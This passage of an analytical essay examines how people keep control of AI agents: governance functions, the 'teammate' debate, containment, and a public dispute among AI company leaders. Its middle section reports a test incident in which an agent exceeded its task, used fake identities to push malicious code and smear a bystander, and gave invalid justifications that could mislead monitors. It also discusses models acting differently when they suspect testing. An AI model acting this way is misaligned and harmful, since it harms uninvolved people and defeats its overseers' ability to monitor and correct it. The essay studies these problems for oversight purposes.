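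| Next step | The owner asks for a separate check of the holiday season | The owner accepts each step the agent suggests |
| Stopping point | The agent stops after checking a full year of orders | The agent stops when it considers the evidence sufficient |
| Final judgment | The owner compares the worst three suppliers and chooses one | The owner signs the agent's recommendation |

A record of who performed each operation would look much the same in both versions. Ru argues that the amount of AI use can't distinguish them, and neither can the sequence of events. A person who reads an AI's draft and submits it may have judged it by independent standards or by standards the AI supplied. An AI can also gain influence over governance without doing more of the work, through how it frames the problem or when it recommends stopping.

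Ru's framework is a theory with testable propositions, and Ru accepts that it would lose support if measures of governance predicted nothing beyond what the amount of AI use predicts. Some of the evidence for it comes from surveys, including one Ru cites in which knowledge workers reported that their effort had moved from doing tasks to overseeing them. Those with more confidence in AI also reported less critical thinking.

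The shop's owner could do their own rough check by writing down the goal, criteria and stopping point before opening the agent, then comparing them with the ones used. A difference isn't necessarily bad, since the owner may have learned something about suppliers from the agent, but the owner can then ask who made the change and why.

Some of these functions are easier to keep than others when the AI is more capable than its supervisor. The owner can set a goal, or order the agent to stop on Friday, without understanding its analysis, but needs much more knowledge to judge whether the analysis is right. An owner who can't follow the agent's reasons may still sign the final decision, but the signature adds little control unless the owner can check the results independently, such as by counting late deliveries over the next six months.

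### The dispute over "teammates"

People who call AI a teammate usually want better coordination. Tsamados and colleagues treat teaming as a form of human control and compare it with supervision, mainly in defence and security. In supervision, a person plans the work, instructs the machine, monitors it, and intervenes when something goes wrong. In teaming, people and AI adjust their roles as the work proceeds, so people contribute to what the system does throughout. Tsamados and colleagues prefer teaming for today's AI models, whose behaviour is hard to predict and which work too fast for a person to supervise in detail.

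They list four requirements for such a team:

- *Shared understanding* of the task, the roles, and what each member can and can't do.
- *Communication* about changes, uncertainty and intended actions.
- *Commitment*, which means sticking to an announced action so that others can plan around it.
- *Conventions* that develop as the team works together.

Commitment also helps with control. If an agent has said it will change only the preview site, a person or program can treat any change to the live site as a sign of a fault or an attack.

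Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that research on teaming is mostly about performance and that human control isn't central to it. Teaming therefore doesn't answer the argument for removing the person. A team that exists only to perform well has a reason to drop its weakest member, who may be human. Much of the research also consists of short laboratory simulations.

Critics, including Shneiderman, say the word "teammate" blurs responsibility. An AI can't testify to an inquiry, lose a licence or pay damages, as a human colleague can. If a company describes a bad decision as the team's, it may be unclear which person has to answer for it. The blame may then fall on whoever was closest to the machine, a pattern Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

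*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* tries to combine human-AI coordination with human responsibility. A co-pilot talks with the pilot, watches for problems, and takes over tasks when needed, but "the co-pilot is not the pilot". The human assigns the AI its duties and can withdraw them. The essay's example of too much hierarchy is the 1977 collision at Tenerife airport, the deadliest accident in aviation history. Junior crew members' reluctance to challenge their captain was one contributing factor, so a machine under human authority should still be able to object.

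Engineers can build a tool that announces its next action and reports its limits, so the coordination requirements don't depend on the word "teammate". But calling a system a "tool" doesn't settle who is responsible, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The critics of "teammate" have the better case, because its defenders can get the coordination they want without a word that suggests the AI shares the blame.

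Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and propose treating AI as part of the self. They argue that safety has to come from people and AI regulating each other, rather than from people constraining an external machine. People would still set goals and make value judgments. But Gutoreva and colleagues also argue that AI shapes people's attention before conscious thought begins, at a level that ordinary oversight can't reach. If so, AI may also influence the judgments people are supposed to contribute.

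One measure they suggest for this coupling is the mutual information between human and AI decisions, which is how much knowing one tells an observer about the other. Mutual information is the same in both directions:

I(human; AI) = I(AI; human)

If the owner and the agent always make the same choice between two equally common options, the value is 1 bit per decision, regardless of who follows whom. It measures how closely they are coupled but not who is steering. To determine that, the shop would need to know who chose first and what each would have chosen alone.

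### Machines that mislead

Most methods for keeping people in control assume that a machine may be mistaken but doesn't mislead. A forecast of an agent's next steps helps only if the agent reports its real plan. MCAS acted on wrong information about the Lion Air flight, but it didn't hide its actions or argue with anyone who noticed them. A misleading machine could adapt its behaviour to what its supervisors can see.

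In the signal detection example, the reviewer with a sensitivity of 1 who rejected 5% of good actions caught about 5 of 20 harmful ones. If the agent's descriptions make harmful actions look exactly like good ones, the reviewer's sensitivity falls to zero, and a reviewer using the same criterion catches only 1 of the 20. If the harmful actions look safer than the good ones, the reviewer catches almost none. Reading the descriptions more carefully may not help if the agent wrote them.

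In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found an agent trying to mislead people outside a test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. It went beyond the task and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. SC Media reported that the agent used another fake account to discredit a man, uninvolved in the test, who had warned the maintainer about the code.

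So the people who stopped the code were not the agent's supervisors. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so it discovered the problem when its general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic. AISI concluded that the margin had been narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

AISI also cautions that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards, and that in some runs a faulty task description made the challenge seem impossible to solve as intended. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, so the behaviour recurred with that model but did not occur in most of its runs.

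AISI could not be sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied this by recreating the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

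The model may have reasoned badly towards a conclusion that let it continue, so these results don't prove that it was trying to deceive its supervisors. Either way, a supervisor who read its reasoning would have found a reassuring explanation for a harmful action. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

Joint tests are also less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested, because it might behave better with a supervisor in an experiment than in ordinary work. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports Anthropic's figures for a newer model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic says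 little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made it better or worse.

Without that information, a good test result is hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. The online shop would have the same difficulty if its agent behaved perfectly in every test.

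### When the AI belongs to the environment

Anything that matters to a joint system but that the system can't effectively control is part of its environment, so an AI that people can't effectively control is part of the environment too. During the July test, AISI didn't effectively control the agent until the alert, after which it stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had the power to stop the agent all along, but couldn't use that power effectively until it knew what the agent was doing.

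The boundary rule doesn't favour people by itself. If an analyst defines the purpose as keeping the shop's prices low, and starts with the AI and its software as the system, a supervisor whom that system can't control counts as part of its environment. The rule gives the human-centred answer only if the analyst first states that the purpose includes people being able to set the goals and change course.

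People can manage an AI outside the joint system's boundary in some of the ways that flight crews manage weather. Crews can't direct a storm, but they can watch it, carry extra fuel, stay well clear, or decide not to fly. Similarly, people who can't control an AI can monitor it independently, keep backups, restrict its access, or decide not to deploy it. The joint system then consists of the people and the machines they use to contain the AI.

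Ashby's law explains why restricting access is useful. People can't prepare a response to everything a capable agent might do on the open internet. If the agent can reach only one copy of one database, they may need just three responses: pause the agent, restore the backup, and cancel its login. AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, as well as monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It argues that good containment shouldn't depend on whether the model tests its boundaries.

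The comparison with weather is limited because an agent, unlike a storm, may behave differently under observation or look for gaps in its containment. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening in new models, some faster than the researchers expected.

Alignment research studies the part of the problem inside the model. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including staying within the limits people have given it. Joint cognitive systems theory can help test whether a supervisor notices a problem, understands it, and has time to respond. The theory has no method for training a model to respect its limits when nobody is watching, or for finding out whether the model's stated reasons led to its actions. Even if alignment succeeded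 completely, people would still have to decide whose intentions the model should follow and who may change them.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly over whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box", as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, wrote that the Axios report described some people at Anthropic as believing that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making.

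The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that two of Anthropic's rivals objected. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Castro quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that neither efficiency nor security justifies giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". His argument is that authority has value apart from performance. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also dismissed his rivals' position as "vibes-based". Constantin (2026) adds in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human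 free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it do particular tasks. In Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), his examples of such tasks are "AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug, or writing software end-to-end". He considered more freedom for AI "clearly desirable in many cases" of this kind. He also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, for example to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

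His distinction is more specific than his rivals' reported phrases, which don't identify which decisions people should keep. But it is harder to apply to long tasks, because an AI that writes software from start to finish also makes many choices about priorities and when the work is good enough. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September and speeds up the development of the next model. That percentage doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff still choose the goals, set the criteria and decide when to stop.

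The same system can also do routine work for one person while governing another. The manager of a benefits office may see an AI that decides claims as doing paperwork, but for applicants it decides whether the state will pay them. Amodei's principle suggests that this decision should stay under democratic control, while his examples suggest that AI may do much of the work. The office would still have to decide who sets the rules for payment, who checks that the AI follows them, and who can change a decision in time for the applicant to pay the rent.
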